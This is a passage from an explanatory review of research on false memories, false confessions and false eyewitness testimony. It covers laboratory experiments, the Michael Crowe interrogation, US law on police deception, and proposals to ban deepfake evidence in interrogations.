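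Belief in genuine actions also dropped, by about two-thirds of a point. Clark and colleagues suggest that memory and confidence may have weakened over the four hours. The drop may also be a side effect of the debriefing, since people who have just learned that a video of them contains fakes have reason to doubt the rest of it. Without an undebriefed group, the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Other experiments have found such a side effect. *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a "tainted truth" effect, in which people who were never misled start to reject true details after being warned about misinformation.

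A correction can itself be false. In *Disowned recollections*, Mazzoni, Clark and Nash (2014) had people perform simple actions and later falsely told them that they had not performed some of them. People's belief that they had performed those actions fell substantially, but their ratings of how well they remembered them hardly changed. This may matter more for testimony than the reverse case, because participants came to doubt accurate memories on someone else's word.

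### What correction undoes

A salute is trivial, and the participants had seen the forged clip only a few hours before they learned it was fake. An implanted childhood memory might be harder to remove, because people build it over weeks and care more about its subject. *Unringing the bell* reports the results of debriefing the 123 people in the Irish lost-in-the-mall replication. The interviewer told participants that the research team, not their relative, had invented the story, and explained how memories become distorted. The interviewer also explained the difference between remembering and believing before asking about each.

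Before the debriefing, 52% of participants believed the story without remembering it. Immediately afterwards, only 6.8% believed it at all. The share who said they remembered getting lost fell more slowly, from 14% to 11% straight after the debriefing, and then to 6% of the 101 people who answered a follow-up survey three days later. Of the 13 people who still remembered the event just after the debriefing, nine no longer believed it had happened.

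The people who kept their memories had earlier described them as clearer and easier to recall, as source monitoring theory would predict. Of the eight who still believed the event had happened, four thought, perhaps rightly, that their relative was mistaken. By the time of the survey, only two people both remembered the event and believed it had happened, and both seemed to be thinking of a different occasion when they had got lost.

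Other debriefings have been less effective. Otgaar and colleagues persuaded people that they had once ridden in a hot-air balloon, then told them the truth. For 40% of those who had formed false memories, belief in the ride fell but the memory stayed vivid, according to In-Mind's *Can you nonbelieve it*. Debriefing doesn't always remove the belief either. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed 373 people a video, gave some of them misinformation about it and interviewed everyone about a week later. Some of those who had been debriefed still endorsed the misinformation.

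All these debriefings depend on knowing the truth. A police officer or therapist who suspects that a memory is false usually can't produce the original footage or name the person who made up the story. In 2021 Aileen Oeberst and colleagues tried a method that doesn't require knowing what really happened. With help from the parents of 52 participants, they suggested to each participant two plausible but false childhood events, such as running away or being in a car accident, alongside two true ones. Over three interviews, some participants faced only mild suggestion, while others were given guided imagery, praise for any detail they produced and repeated encouragement to try harder. By the end of the third interview, 27% of those given mild suggestion and 56% of the others had false memories.

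The interviewers then tried to undo the false memories without saying that any event was false. They reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and asked where their memory of each of the four events came from. They also explained that repeatedly asking someone to remember something can create a false memory, and asked participants to think again with this in mind. False memories fell to 15% in the group that had faced mild suggestion and 23% in the other. The University of Portsmouth (2021), where one of the researchers worked, reports that the procedure did not harm memories of the true events.

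This seems to contradict Clark and colleagues, who found that correction removed belief but left some of the memory. In Oeberst's experiment, the memories mostly disappeared while the belief remained. *Unringing the bell* reports that about 60% of the people who had faced strong suggestion still accepted the false event after the procedure. A year later, after a full debriefing, about 25% still accepted or remembered it.

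The most likely explanation is that the two corrections gave people different information. Clark and colleagues told participants that an action had never happened. Being told this settles what to believe, but it doesn't remove a mental image, particularly when people have just watched a realistic clip of the scene twice. Oeberst and colleagues gave participants reasons to doubt where their images came from, so participants stopped treating the images as memories. But they still had their parents' word that the events were real, and no reason yet to reject it. The Irish debriefing supports this explanation. It dealt with childhood events, as Oeberst's study did, but the researchers told people outright that the story was false, as Clark's team did. As in Clark's study, belief fell sharply at once and memory declined more slowly.

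Differences in method probably widen the gap. Clark and colleagues asked people to rate memory separately from belief, so a person could score high on one and low on the other. Oeberst's coders used the scheme by Scoboria and colleagues, in which a report counts as a false memory only if the person accepts to some degree that the event happened. A vivid image of an event that the person no longer believed had happened would therefore still count in Clark's figures but not in Oeberst's. Clark and colleagues also took their last ratings during the debriefing session, and the Irish results suggest that some memories need a few days to fade.

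It is unclear how well the gentler method works elsewhere. Bücken and colleagues tested a more active version with students, most of them Belgian. Participants first marked which of 20 childhood events had happened to them. A week later, the researchers showed them five events they had supposedly confirmed, including one they had denied, such as losing their swimming trunks in a pool. The researchers did not rely on parents, whose memories might have been wrong. After an imagination exercise, 18.4% of 294 people reported a false belief or a false memory of the event.

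The next day, about half the participants watched a video on the sources of memories and practised telling apart things they had seen, heard about and imagined. The rest learned about the effects of playing music on the brain and played Tetris. The training made no difference. Afterwards, 25.5% of those who had received it gave a false report, compared with 25.2% of the others. For reports that included invented details, the results also ruled out a reduction as large as 15 percentage points, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest reduction they would consider worthwhile.

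Bücken and colleagues suggest that false memories produced this way may be especially resistant to correction, but there were few memories to correct. In 28 of the trained group's 35 false reports, the person believed in the event more strongly than they claimed to remember it. Teaching such people where mental images come from gives them little reason to change their minds, because their belief rests on being told that they had confirmed the event themselves. Similarly, Oeberst's participants gave up many of their false memories, but most of those who had faced strong suggestion still accepted that the event had happened.

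## False accusations in the laboratory: confessing and bearing witness to acts that never happened

People lose nothing by accepting that they once saluted or lost their swimming trunks in a pool. An accusation of wrongdoing gives them a reason to resist, so it is a harder test of the power of false evidence. Psychologists can't ethically accuse volunteers of murder, so they have used small offences, such as pressing a forbidden key, taking play money or cheating on a test.

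### The forbidden key

*The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996) reports the best-known of these experiments. Students typed letters while another student read them aloud. The experimenter had warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer and lose the data. The researchers had programmed the computer to crash after a few minutes, and when it did, the experimenter accused the typist of pressing the key. None of the typists had pressed it, and all of them denied it at first.

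The student reading the letters was secretly working for the researchers. She read at either 43 or 67 letters a minute. She told half of the participants that she had seen them press the key, and the rest that she had not seen what happened. The experimenter then asked the participant to sign a confession, and outside the room a second accomplice asked what had gone wrong. *False Confessions in the Lab* (Rassin and Israëls, 2014) gives the results for each group.

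| | Slow, no witness | Fast, no witness | Slow, witness | Fast, witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 35% | 65% | 89% | 100% |
| Internalised | 0% | 12% | 44% | 65% |
| Confabulated | 0% | 0% | 6% | 35% |

In the slow group without a witness, a third of the students signed but none came to believe the charge. The false witness changed what students believed much more than the pace did. Woody, Stewart and Pulos (2018), in *The prevalence of false confessions in experimental laboratory simulations*, later pooled experiments of this kind and found that false evidence made false confessions more likely, while typing speed had no effect. Fewer people confessed when the key was somewhere they were unlikely to hit by accident.

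A weakness of the task is that the accusation was plausible. The students had watched the computer crash, and an accidental keystroke would explain it well. People who type quickly know that they hit wrong keys without noticing, so not remembering a keystroke is very poor evidence that it didn't happen.

Critics also objected that the students had little to lose by confessing. *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* (Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues, 2021) describes a Dutch replication by Robert Horselenberg and colleagues in which students were threatened with losing 80% of their pay. The experimenter claimed to have seen them touch the forbidden key, this time SHIFT. About four in five of the 34 students still confessed, so the threat of a modest financial loss doesn't seem to protect people from confessing falsely when the accusation is this plausible.

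### Accused of taking money

Nash and Wade designed their gambling quiz so that students saw nothing go wrong. The only evidence against them was a doctored video, in which a red cross had replaced the green tick on the student's screen. In the first experiment, 15 randomly chosen students watched a clip of 10 to 20 seconds, and another 15 only heard that a video showed them taking the money.

Each student started with £115 in fake money, supposedly the previous player's winnings, and tried to increase it for the next player. When the experimenter accused them a few hours later, they were therefore led to believe that they had also spoiled someone else's data. Students who refused to sign had little to gain by holding out, because the experimenter told them that the professor in charge would probably withhold their £6 fee anyway, given how clear the video was.

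All 30 students signed. Everyone who had watched the video signed at the first request, but four of those who had only heard about it needed a second.

However, a single slip was quite plausible, because the students had answered ten of the 15 questions wrongly on average and had returned money each time. In their second experiment, Nash and Wade therefore accused 30 new students of taking money three times, and those shown the video saw three doctored clips. Twenty outside volunteers had rated how plausible it was that they could do this without remembering it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.30 for taking money once and 1.75 for three times.

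The table gives the number of students out of 15 in each group.

| | Experiment 1: told | Experiment 1: saw | Experiment 2: told | Experiment 2: saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Full internalisation | 9 (60%) | 10 (67%) | 2 (13%) | 11 (73%) |
| Partial internalisation | 1 (7%) | 5 (33%) | 7 (47%) | 2 (13%) |
| No internalisation | 5 (33%) | 0 | 6 (40%) | 2 (13%) |
| Speculated or confabulated | 1 (7%) | 2 (13%) | 0 | 5 (33%) |

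In the second experiment, 14 of the 15 students who had heard about a video but not seen it signed the confession, but only two of them fully believed they had done what it described.

The less plausible accusation greatly reduced full belief among students who only heard about the video, but not among those who saw it. This fits Mazzoni and Kirsch's account of how people judge claims about their past. A student might easily have missed one slip, so hearing that a recording existed could be enough to convince them. Three slips are harder to miss, so not remembering them is a better reason for doubt, and the students apparently needed to see the footage to overcome that doubt.

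The video may also have helped students imagine how they could have made the mistake. When the experimenter asked for a written explanation, students who had seen the video were more likely to offer one, such as "I must have been expecting to get the question right". An explanation could make the accusation easier to believe, but people who already believe it also have more reason to look for an explanation.

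The evidence that seeing the video increased internalisation is less consistent than the percentages suggest. In the first experiment, the difference was statistically significant only when Nash and Wade counted partial internalisation along with full (p = .04). In the second, it was significant only for full internalisation (p = .003). The combined results are more consistent. Of the 30 students who saw a video, 21 fully internalised the accusation, compared with 11 of the 30 who did not see one. Only two of those who saw a video showed no sign of believing the accusation, compared with 11 of those who did not. The drop from 60% to 13% among students who saw no video is less reliable, because it compares separate experiments and amounts to a difference of seven people.

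The coding may also have overstated the video's effect, since someone who has just watched the clip can describe what it shows in words that sound like full belief. The observers could have mistaken such a description for belief even though they didn't know which group a student belonged to.

Nash and Wade did not accuse any group of students without mentioning evidence, so they could not tell how many would have signed, or believed the charge, on the experimenter's word alone. Many of those who had only heard about the video said afterwards that they would not have believed the accusation without it. The computer-crash experiment also suggests that false evidence adds to the effect of an accusation, but it used a different offence and a different kind of evidence. In both experiments, students could confess to carelessness without admitting dishonesty.

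Few students were suspicious. In the second experiment, the researchers replaced four students who suspected something about the study. Two of them had seen the doctored clips, but neither suggested that the footage had been altered.

### Bearing witness against someone else

In *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, Wade, Green and Nash (2010) used the same quiz to test whether false evidence leads people to accuse others. Sixty people each played next to a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The two players had separate screens but shared a bank, and the experimenters promised a prize to whoever won the most. Later they told each participant that the partner had cheated. A third of the participants heard nothing about a video, a third heard that one existed, and a third watched a doctored clip of the partner keeping money that belonged in the bank.

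The researchers asked all participants to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating, which could support disciplinary action. They told them to sign only if they had seen it happen. Participants who had watched the clip were three times more likely to sign than those in either of the other groups.

The exact rates are harder to establish because two accounts of the experiment differ. University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts* reports that nearly 40% of those who saw the clip signed at the first request and another 10% at the second, compared with 10% of those who had only heard about a video and about 5% of the rest. These figures imply that about 22% of all participants signed, but Wright, Nash and Wade (2015), in *Encouraging eyewitnesses to falsely corroborate allegations*, put the overall rate at 28%. The two lowest figures may therefore count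 only signatures at the first request. If 28% signed overall and seeing the clip tripled the rate, then about half of those who saw it signed, as did about one in six in each of the other groups.

The university also says that almost half of the people who saw the clip were prepared to believe it over what they had actually seen, but the signatures don't show this. Participants had been busy with their own questions, so many probably had no clear memory of the partner's play for the clip to contradict. Some may have signed to help because they believed the partner had cheated, even though they knew they hadn't seen it.

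Unlike the confession experiments, this one included people who heard an accusation with no mention of a video. Few of them signed, and telling people that a video existed made no clear difference, although with about 20 people per group the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In the confession experiments, nearly everyone who heard about a video signed. A player accused of a slip could sign after conceding only that it might have happened, whereas a witness had to claim to have seen something.

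Wright and colleagues tested whether a friendly interviewer makes false testimony more likely. Police guidelines recommend building rapport because people tend to give fuller and more accurate accounts when they have it. Before the quiz, the experimenter spent about five minutes either chatting warmly with the participant or turning away and answering in monosyllables. She kept the same manner that afternoon, when she accused the participant's partner of cheating. Half of the 72 participants only heard about a video, and the others also watched a doctored clip.

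With 18 people in each group, the statistics that Wright and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of signatures.

| Experimenter's manner and evidence | After first request | After second request |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, told of video | 1 | 4 |
| Friendly, told of video | 8 | 10 |
| Cold, saw video | 8 | 10 |
| Friendly, saw video | 9 | 14 |

Five minutes of small talk thus had about as much effect as a forged video. At the first request, adding friendliness to the video made almost no difference. Wright and colleagues suggest that both work by making the experimenter more credible, so either is enough. But after the second request, there was no longer statistical evidence of this overlap, and the effects of friendliness and the video seemed to add together.

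Of the 38 people who signed, seven went beyond agreement and invented details of the cheating for a stranger in the waiting room. One claimed to have noticed the partner "scooping up a lot of money". People in all four groups invented details, so the forged clip was not necessary.

The groups who met a cold experimenter signed at about the same rates as participants in the earlier witness experiment, which replicates the effect of the video. The effect of friendliness is harder to interpret because no group met a neutral experimenter. Coldness may have discouraged people from helping as much as warmth encouraged them. The researchers also replaced 21 people, 20 of them from the cold groups, who had not found the experimenter as friendly or unfriendly as intended. This sharpened the contrast but meant the groups were no longer strictly random.

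Other experiments have found that friendly interviewers protect witnesses against misleading information. Wright and colleagues point out that their participants could help the experimenter by signing, because she said that disciplinary action would let her reclaim the money she spent on that day's participants. In the earlier experiments, no particular answer would have helped the interviewer.

This kind of testimony is misleading even if the video is genuine and the accused person is guilty. Wright and colleagues imagine a customer in a jewellery shop who fails to notice a theft behind her, later watches the security footage, and agrees to testify that she saw the theft. A court would count her statement as independent support for the recording, although it came from the recording. Saul Kassin calls this "corroboration inflation". In an experiment he ran with Lisa Hasel, more than half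 of the witnesses changed whom they identified from a line-up after hearing which members had confessed or denied guilt.

### Remembering a crime

Nash and Wade suspected that some of their students would have developed false memories if given longer to imagine the offence, but they thought it unethical to leave students under accusation for that long. Shaw and Porter (2015) made a more sustained attempt in *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*. They falsely told 30 young adults that, in early adolescence, the participants had committed a theft, an assault or an assault with a weapon, and that the police had become involved. They told another 30 about an invented emotional event that was not a crime. Over three interviews, the researchers encouraged participants to return mentally to the scene and imagine what had happened.

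By the end, Shaw and Porter classed 21 of the 30 people accused of a crime (70%) as having a false memory of it. These 21 had repeated the place and the friend's name that the interviewer had supplied, and their accounts contained at least ten details. At the debriefing, they also said they had believed the event happened and that they had forgotten it.

These rules don't separate remembering from believing, because someone who accepts the accusation and tries to work out how it might have happened can easily produce ten details. The psychologists who recoded the transcripts also got 70% with these rules, so their lower rates of 26% and 30% came from schemes that do make the distinction. Under either of those schemes, another 13 of the 30 people accepted that they had committed the crime, or pictured it, without seeming to remember it.

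The same psychologists asked more than 300 people online to read some of the transcripts that Shaw and Porter had counted as memories. The readers rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that the speaker was remembering the event. In two experiments, their ratings averaged 66 and 52 for transcripts still counted as memories after the recoding, and 17 and 22 for those reclassified as beliefs. The stricter coding is thus closer to what most people mean by remembering.

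Even by the lower count, about one in four people appeared to remember a crime they had never committed. With only 30 people in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%. The memories were also set at an age people can plausibly forget a good deal about, and they took three interviews to develop. The experiment is not evidence that a single clip of a recent event would produce false memories at a similar rate.

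### How often innocent people confess in experiments

Rassin and Israëls collected 21 experiments on false confessions and found that, on average, 45% of innocent participants confessed. The rates ranged from 4% to 100%, with the highest in Nash and Wade's first experiment. Because the tasks differed so much, the average is a poor guide to how readily people in general confess. Woody and colleagues found, for example, that typing tasks produce more false confessions than cheating tasks do.

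Melissa Russano and colleagues introduced the standard cheating task in 2005. Each student was paired with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers, and the two were given problems, some of which they had to solve alone. In half of the cases the partner asked for help with one of these, and most students gave it. The experimenter later accused every student of cheating, so some of the accused were guilty and others innocent.

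When the experimenter used no tactics, 46% of the guilty students and 6% of the innocent ones confessed. When the experimenter offered a deal and played down the seriousness of the offence, the rates rose to 87% and 43%. The tactics produced more true confessions but made a confession much weaker evidence of guilt. Guilty students were almost eight times as likely to confess as innocent ones without the tactics, but only twice as likely with them.

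Even if 45% of innocent people confess, the share of confessions that are false can be much lower. Rassin and Israëls imagine 100 suspects, ten of them innocent. If 45% of the innocent and 74% of the guilty confess, as in the experiments they reviewed, about 6% of the confessions will be false. But the 74% comes only from cheating experiments, in which 24% of innocent participants confessed. Replacing the 45% with 24% would lower the share of false confessions to between 3% and 4%.

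Comparing ways of questioning people is more informative than an average rate of false confession. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 studies, including some that used false-evidence ploys. In these ploys, an interrogator falsely claims to have incriminating evidence or displays fake evidence. They roughly tripled the odds of a false confession compared with simply asking whether the person did it (odds ratio 2.98, 95% confidence interval 1.59 to 5.59). If 20% of innocent people would confess when asked directly, about 43% would confess after such a ploy.

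Catlin and colleagues urge caution about this estimate because the direct and indirect comparisons behind it did not agree well. Other accusatory tactics had about the same effect, with an odds ratio of 3.12. These experiments give good reason to think that false evidence increases false confessions, but not that it does so more than other forms of pressure.

Many ordinary students confess falsely in the laboratory, but it is less clear whether some people are especially vulnerable. Rassin and Israëls thought there was little evidence of a link with personality. Otgaar and colleagues, who also looked at studies of prisoners and suspects, concluded that suggestible people, who readily accept what others tell them, are more likely to confess falsely. The prisoner studies have a serious weakness, since researchers often can't check whether a confession that a prisoner calls false really was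 false.

Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski, in *False Confessions*, argue that staged exercises with students can't reproduce the pressures of a serious criminal investigation. They define a confession as admitting a crime while recognising that the act was legally wrong, which would exclude admitting to pressing the wrong key or misreading a quiz screen. Rassin and Israëls accept that applying the results to real suspects is problematic, but they note that both the pressure and the consequences are weaker in experiments. A student who refuses to sign has to meet a professor and may forfeit a few pounds, while a suspect who refuses may face many more hours of questioning.

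## False evidence in police interrogations

Observers in the United States and Britain have found that the vast majority of police interrogations last between about half an hour and two hours. False confessions tend to come out of much longer ones. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo collected 125 proven false confessions from the United States, and the interrogations whose length was recorded averaged 16.3 hours. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a 2025 scientific review by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, lists long isolation, false evidence, and remarks that hint at leniency by making the crime sound excusable among the main risk factors for a false confession.

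### How innocent suspects come to doubt themselves

While working as a detective, the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson drew a false confession from a man accused of theft. Gudjonsson told The Psychologist that the man accepted the allegation without any real memory of the theft and did not trust his own memory during the questioning. This case and others led Gudjonsson and James MacKeith to describe "memory distrust syndrome", an extreme distrust of one's own memory.

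*The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* (Gudjonsson, 2021) describes five stages by which a suspect may come to make an internalised confession. First, something such as an arrest or leading questions makes them distrust their memory (trigger). While they are confused, the police persuade them that they could have committed the crime (plausibility). They then accept that they may have done it (acceptance) and try to work out how it happened, often with help from the police (memory reconstruction). Finally, the confusion lifts, and they usually retract the confession (resolution).

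The thought "I would remember that" should keep an innocent person from finding their guilt plausible, and it is harder to overcome when the crime is more serious. But the psychologist Daniel Schacter points out that people can find it plausible that they forgot even a violent crime if they were drunk, or if they believe that the mind represses horrifying events. An interrogator who wants to persuade an innocent person of their guilt therefore has to explain the missing memory as well as offer proof of the crime.

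### The interrogation of Michael Crowe

In January 1998, someone stabbed 12-year-old Stephanie Crowe to death in her bedroom in Escondido, California. Police separated her 14-year-old brother, Michael, from his parents and questioned him four times in three days. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later reproduced much of the questioning in *Crowe v. Wrisley* (2010), its ruling on a lawsuit by the families of Michael and two other boys.

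The trigger came in the third interview. Michael felt sick and had complained that he couldn't see his parents. A detective tested him with a "computer voice stress analyzer", a device nobody has validated for detecting lies, and told him the government had long controlled it because it was so accurate. The detective said the test had found deception in some of Michael's answers, and asked whether Michael might be blocking something out in his subconscious. Another detective then claimed that police had found blood in Michael's room and knew who the killer was, and asked what Michael had done with the knife.

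When Michael swore that he was innocent, the detective suggested that he had killed Stephanie and forgotten it. Michael asked if the detective was sure, and he replied that he was absolutely sure about the evidence. Michael began to sob and asked how he could have done it, but he still objected that forgetting such a thing was "not possible". The next day, the detectives suggested as an explanation that there was a good Michael, who helped his sister with her maths, and a bad Michael, who could have killed her. Michael eventually said, "I'm afraid that there is someone else inside of me."

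The detectives also pressed him to reconstruct the killing. They invented a game in which he had to explain the evidence and was not allowed to say "I don't know". He guessed that the weapon was a knife because they had asked him about one. "All I know that I did is what you told me," he said. They then told him he would get help if he confessed, but jail if the system had to prove its case. Michael warned them that what he was about to say was "a complete lie", then said he had stabbed Stephanie three times out of jealousy. He couldn't tell them where he had got the knife or what he had done with it.

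At the end of the interview, which lasted more than six hours, Michael said, "I think I did it." He still remembered nothing, and accepted his guilt only by inferring it from his sister's death and the evidence the detectives had described. His story of the stabbing was separate from this belief and was compliance, since he knew he was making it up.

Michael did not go through the stages in order. He seemed close to accepting his guilt on the second day, went back to denying it on the third, and invented an account of the killing before saying he thought he had done it. Gudjonsson's sequence comes from case histories like this one, and it is a better guide to what happens in them than to the order in which it happens. The case also doesn't isolate the effect of the false evidence, since the appeals judges thought the offer of help instead of jail finally produced the confession.

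The case took 13 months to resolve in court. A judge excluded most of the third interview and all of the fourth because the police had coerced Michael. A laboratory then found Stephanie's blood on a man's shirt. Police had taken the shirt from him on the day her family found her body, after neighbours reported him for bothering people in the area. Prosecutors moved to drop the charges in February 1999.

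Detectives also used the voice analyser on two of Michael's friends. They told Aaron Houser that it had shown he was involved and that there was physical evidence against him, but he maintained his innocence for nine and a half hours. Joshua Treadway gave in during an overnight interrogation in which a detective repeatedly refused to let him sleep. He said that Aaron had given him the knife used in the murder, and the detective told him he had now "passed" the test. Michael may have been easier to persuade than his friends because he had been at home with a fever that night, whereas they would have had to forget a journey to the house as well as a killing.

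Other suspects have gone further than Michael and formed false memories of the crime. In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother dead, and police told him he had failed an infallible lie-detector test. He first said the test was giving him doubts, and hours later that "it really looks like I did it". Eventually he described a vivid false memory of slashing her throat with a razor. In a Nebraska murder case, four innocent people confessed after they heard of evidence against them and a police psychologist told them they had repressed their memories. DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later, but two still had vivid "memories" of the murder.

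Gudjonsson considers such lasting effects exceptional. He finds that most internalised confessions are resolved within hours, and that most suspects never fully believe they are guilty. They accept that they may have committed the crime, or probably did, which is closer to a change of belief than to a stable false memory. Laboratory experiments have produced similar results.

### How common false confessions are

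Nobody knows how often innocent suspects confess. Kassin and colleagues report that, of the more than 3,600 wrongly convicted people in the US National Registry of Exonerations, 13% had confessed. The Innocence Project, which uses DNA testing to investigate convictions, puts the figure at nearly 30%, but it also counts cases in which a co-defendant's confession implicated the exonerated person. In homicide cases, the figure is 23% in the National Registry and 61% in the Innocence Project's data. Of the 136 exonerations in a newer European registry covering 20 countries, 37% involved false confessions.

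These percentages describe known miscarriages of justice, so they don't give the chance that an innocent suspect will confess or the share of all confessions that are false. Registries also miss people whose innocence emerges before trial, as Michael Crowe's did, and many who plead guilty to a lesser charge and whose cases get no further scrutiny. The totals also don't separate suspects who came to believe the accusation from those who confessed without believing it.

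Surveys can reach people whom the registries miss. Gudjonsson and colleagues surveyed 2,726 pupils in seven European countries who had been interrogated by police, and 13.8% said they had confessed falsely. The figure was 33.4% in a study of Scottish prisoners. But researchers can't verify these reports, and many such confessions are unrelated to false evidence. In another study, 17% of young detainees reported a false confession, and about half of those said they had been protecting someone else.

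Case histories establish that internalised confessions occur and that false evidence has caused some of them. Neither case histories nor laboratory experiments can show how often either happens in real interrogations, so both numbers are unknown.

### What American law allows

In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), police had falsely told a murder suspect that an associate had implicated him. The US Supreme Court held that the lie was relevant but did not by itself make his confession involuntary, and that judges must consider all the circumstances. Logan writes in *Deepfakes in Interrogations* that the Court assumed an innocent person would not confess.

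*Frazier* concerned one spoken lie, but Kassin and colleagues see no apparent limit on the number or seriousness of the spoken lies American police may now tell. Courts can still exclude a confession if the questioning as a whole was coercive, as the judge did in Michael Crowe's case, but suspects and police can't easily predict when that will happen.

A Florida appeals court set a stricter limit on police deception in *State v. Cayward* (1989). Police suspected a 19-year-old man of sexually assaulting and killing his five-year-old niece. They forged two laboratory reports stating that semen on her underwear was his, and he confessed after seeing them. The court upheld the exclusion of his confession. It distinguished lying to a suspect from forging documents, partly because a forged report could remain in a file and later be mistaken for genuine evidence in court.

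That reasoning protects courts from forgeries, but it does less to protect suspects from false beliefs, since spoken claims were enough to make Michael Crowe doubt himself. Not all courts make the same distinction. Brickey (2026), in *Police and AI*, reports that police in some places can still show suspects fake laboratory reports and photographs.

Illinois and Oregon passed laws in 2021 against police lying to minors in interrogations. By early 2025, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, Minnesota, Nevada and Utah had passed similar measures. In the lawsuit over the Crowe investigation, a detective asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether techniques that courts had approved, "such as lying", become coercive when police use them on a minor, according to SCOTUSblog's *McDonough v. Crowe*. The Court declined to hear the case in January 2011, leaving the question open.

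### The dispute over deception

Supporters of deception argue that some crimes leave little evidence, and that a guilty suspect has no reason to confess unless they think the police can prove the case. Healy, in *Designed Deceit*, opposes using deepfakes in interrogations but accepts that traditional lies have been effective, citing a 2001 article by the legal scholar Laurie Magid. Supporters can also point out that nobody has shown false confessions to be common. As Rassin and Israëls calculated, if police mostly interrogate guilty people, most confessions will be true even when a tactic often misleads the innocent.

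This argument has some force, but not knowing the rate of false confessions doesn't show that it is low. Lying also has to be compared with other ways of questioning people, such as the approach taught to police in England, who learn to build rapport, ask open questions and gather information instead of pressing for a confession. Kassin and colleagues cite an analysis of experiments in which the odds of a false confession were about four times as high with false evidence as in information-gathering interviews. They conclude that information-gathering interviews produce a better ratio of true to false confessions. If so, police don't have to choose between lying to suspects and letting guilty ones go.

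False confessions can also leave the real offender free. Kassin and colleagues describe a study of wrongful convictions in which DNA evidence later identified 109 true perpetrators. Of these, 102 had committed 337 further offences between them, including 43 homicides. The study covered wrongful convictions of all kinds, not only those involving false confessions. Its figures may overstate the typical harm, because people who keep offending are probably easier to identify through DNA.

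A milder ploy is to bluff by saying that evidence exists without claiming that it incriminates the suspect. When Jennifer Perillo and Saul Kassin told innocent students that a camera had recorded their session, the students became more likely to confess to cheating, even though only a guilty person should fear such a recording. Kassin and colleagues suggest that innocent people expect the recording to clear them later, which makes it easier to give in now.

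Kassin and colleagues propose banning false-evidence ploys altogether and excluding any confession that follows one. They list England, Germany, Spain, Japan, Australia and the Nordic countries among the places that already ban such ploys. In a survey of 87 experts on confessions, 94% thought the link between false evidence and false confessions was reliable enough to present in court.

A ban on lying would not remove every kind of false evidence. A detective may trust a worthless lie-detection device, and its result will affect the suspect as much as a lie would. Police may also ignore the rules. Icelandic law already forbade lying to suspects in the 1970s, when police investigated the disappearances of two men. They questioned one suspect for at least 340 hours and held him in solitary confinement for 741 days. Iceland's Supreme Court convicted six people in 1980, largely because of their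 confessions, and overturned the convictions of the five men among them in 2018.

### Deepfakes in the interrogation room

Police have staged false evidence without special technology. Healy recounts the interrogation of Marty Tankleff, a 17-year-old who had found his mother dead and his father unconscious. A detective faked a phone call where Tankleff could hear it, then told him that his father had come out of a coma and accused him. His father never woke up. Tankleff asked, "Could I have blacked out and done it?" and then confessed. He was exonerated 18 years later.

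The detective could have played Tankleff a deepfake of his father's voice. Healy compares a spoken lie to hearsay, because the suspect has only the officer's word for it, whereas a recording seems to let suspects see or hear the proof for themselves. In one of his hypothetical cases, a suspect passed out drunk on the night of a murder, and police show him a synthetic video of himself cutting the victim's throat in a bar. The drinking explains why he remembers nothing. The video gives him apparent proof and a scene to imagine, so it could act on several of Gudjonsson's stages at once.

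Logan is also concerned that people are bad at recognising deepfakes but confident in their ability to do so, and that many believe police are not allowed to lie about evidence, let alone fabricate it. A case from Israel illustrates the second concern. Detectives falsely told Roman Zadorov, a murder suspect, that they had found the victim's blood on his tools and clothes. That night he asked his cellmate whether police could make up evidence. The cellmate, an undercover detective, assured him that they wouldn't, and Zadorov later confessed. A court has since overturned his conviction.

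Healy acknowledges that the psychological studies he relies on did not test deepfakes. The closest evidence comes from experiments with doctored footage of small offences. In Nash and Wade's quiz experiment, seeing a video persuaded more students than hearing about one. This evidence supports the view that a recording can make a spoken lie more persuasive, but it does not show how much difference a recording would make in a murder interrogation, where the accusation is less plausible and the other pressures are far greater.

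A fabricated recording also gives the suspect more details to check, such as clothing or the layout of a room. A guilty person knows what happened and may notice errors in the scene and realize the police are bluffing, but an innocent person who believes they blacked out has no memory to compare it with. Deepfakes could therefore be less effective on guilty suspects than on vulnerable innocent ones, although this has yet to be tested.

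Healy, Brickey and Logan all call for bans. Healy would treat any confession obtained with a deepfake as involuntary. Brickey wants state legislatures to prohibit the use of AI to create false evidence for interrogations. Logan argues that courts should reconsider *Frazier*, and that a clear ban would guide police and judges better than the current voluntariness test. He also warns that if courts tolerate police deepfakes, jurors and witnesses may start to doubt genuine evidence.

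A ban limited to deepfakes would be easy to justify, for reasons similar to those the Florida court gave for rejecting forged laboratory reports. But it would still let police lie verbally about evidence, and spoken lies were enough to produce false confessions from Crowe, Reilly and Tankleff. The evidence of harm from real interrogations supports the wider ban that Kassin and colleagues propose at least as well as it supports an AI-specific rule.

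The legal articles do not document any police force showing a deepfake to a suspect. Healy's examples are hypothetical, and Logan writes of an "inevitable coming use". The nearest real event is a criminal investigation in England into whether a Derbyshire police officer used AI to produce evidence in several cases. The OECD's *Police Officer Investigated for AI-Fabricated Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026) describes the investigation and calls it the first known British case of its kind. Thomsen's *Politibetjent efterforskes* (2026) reports that police had taken the officer off frontline duty but had made no arrests by mid-June 2026. The allegation concerns creating evidence for criminal cases, not using it to extract a confession.

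## AI-edited pictures and AI-generated video

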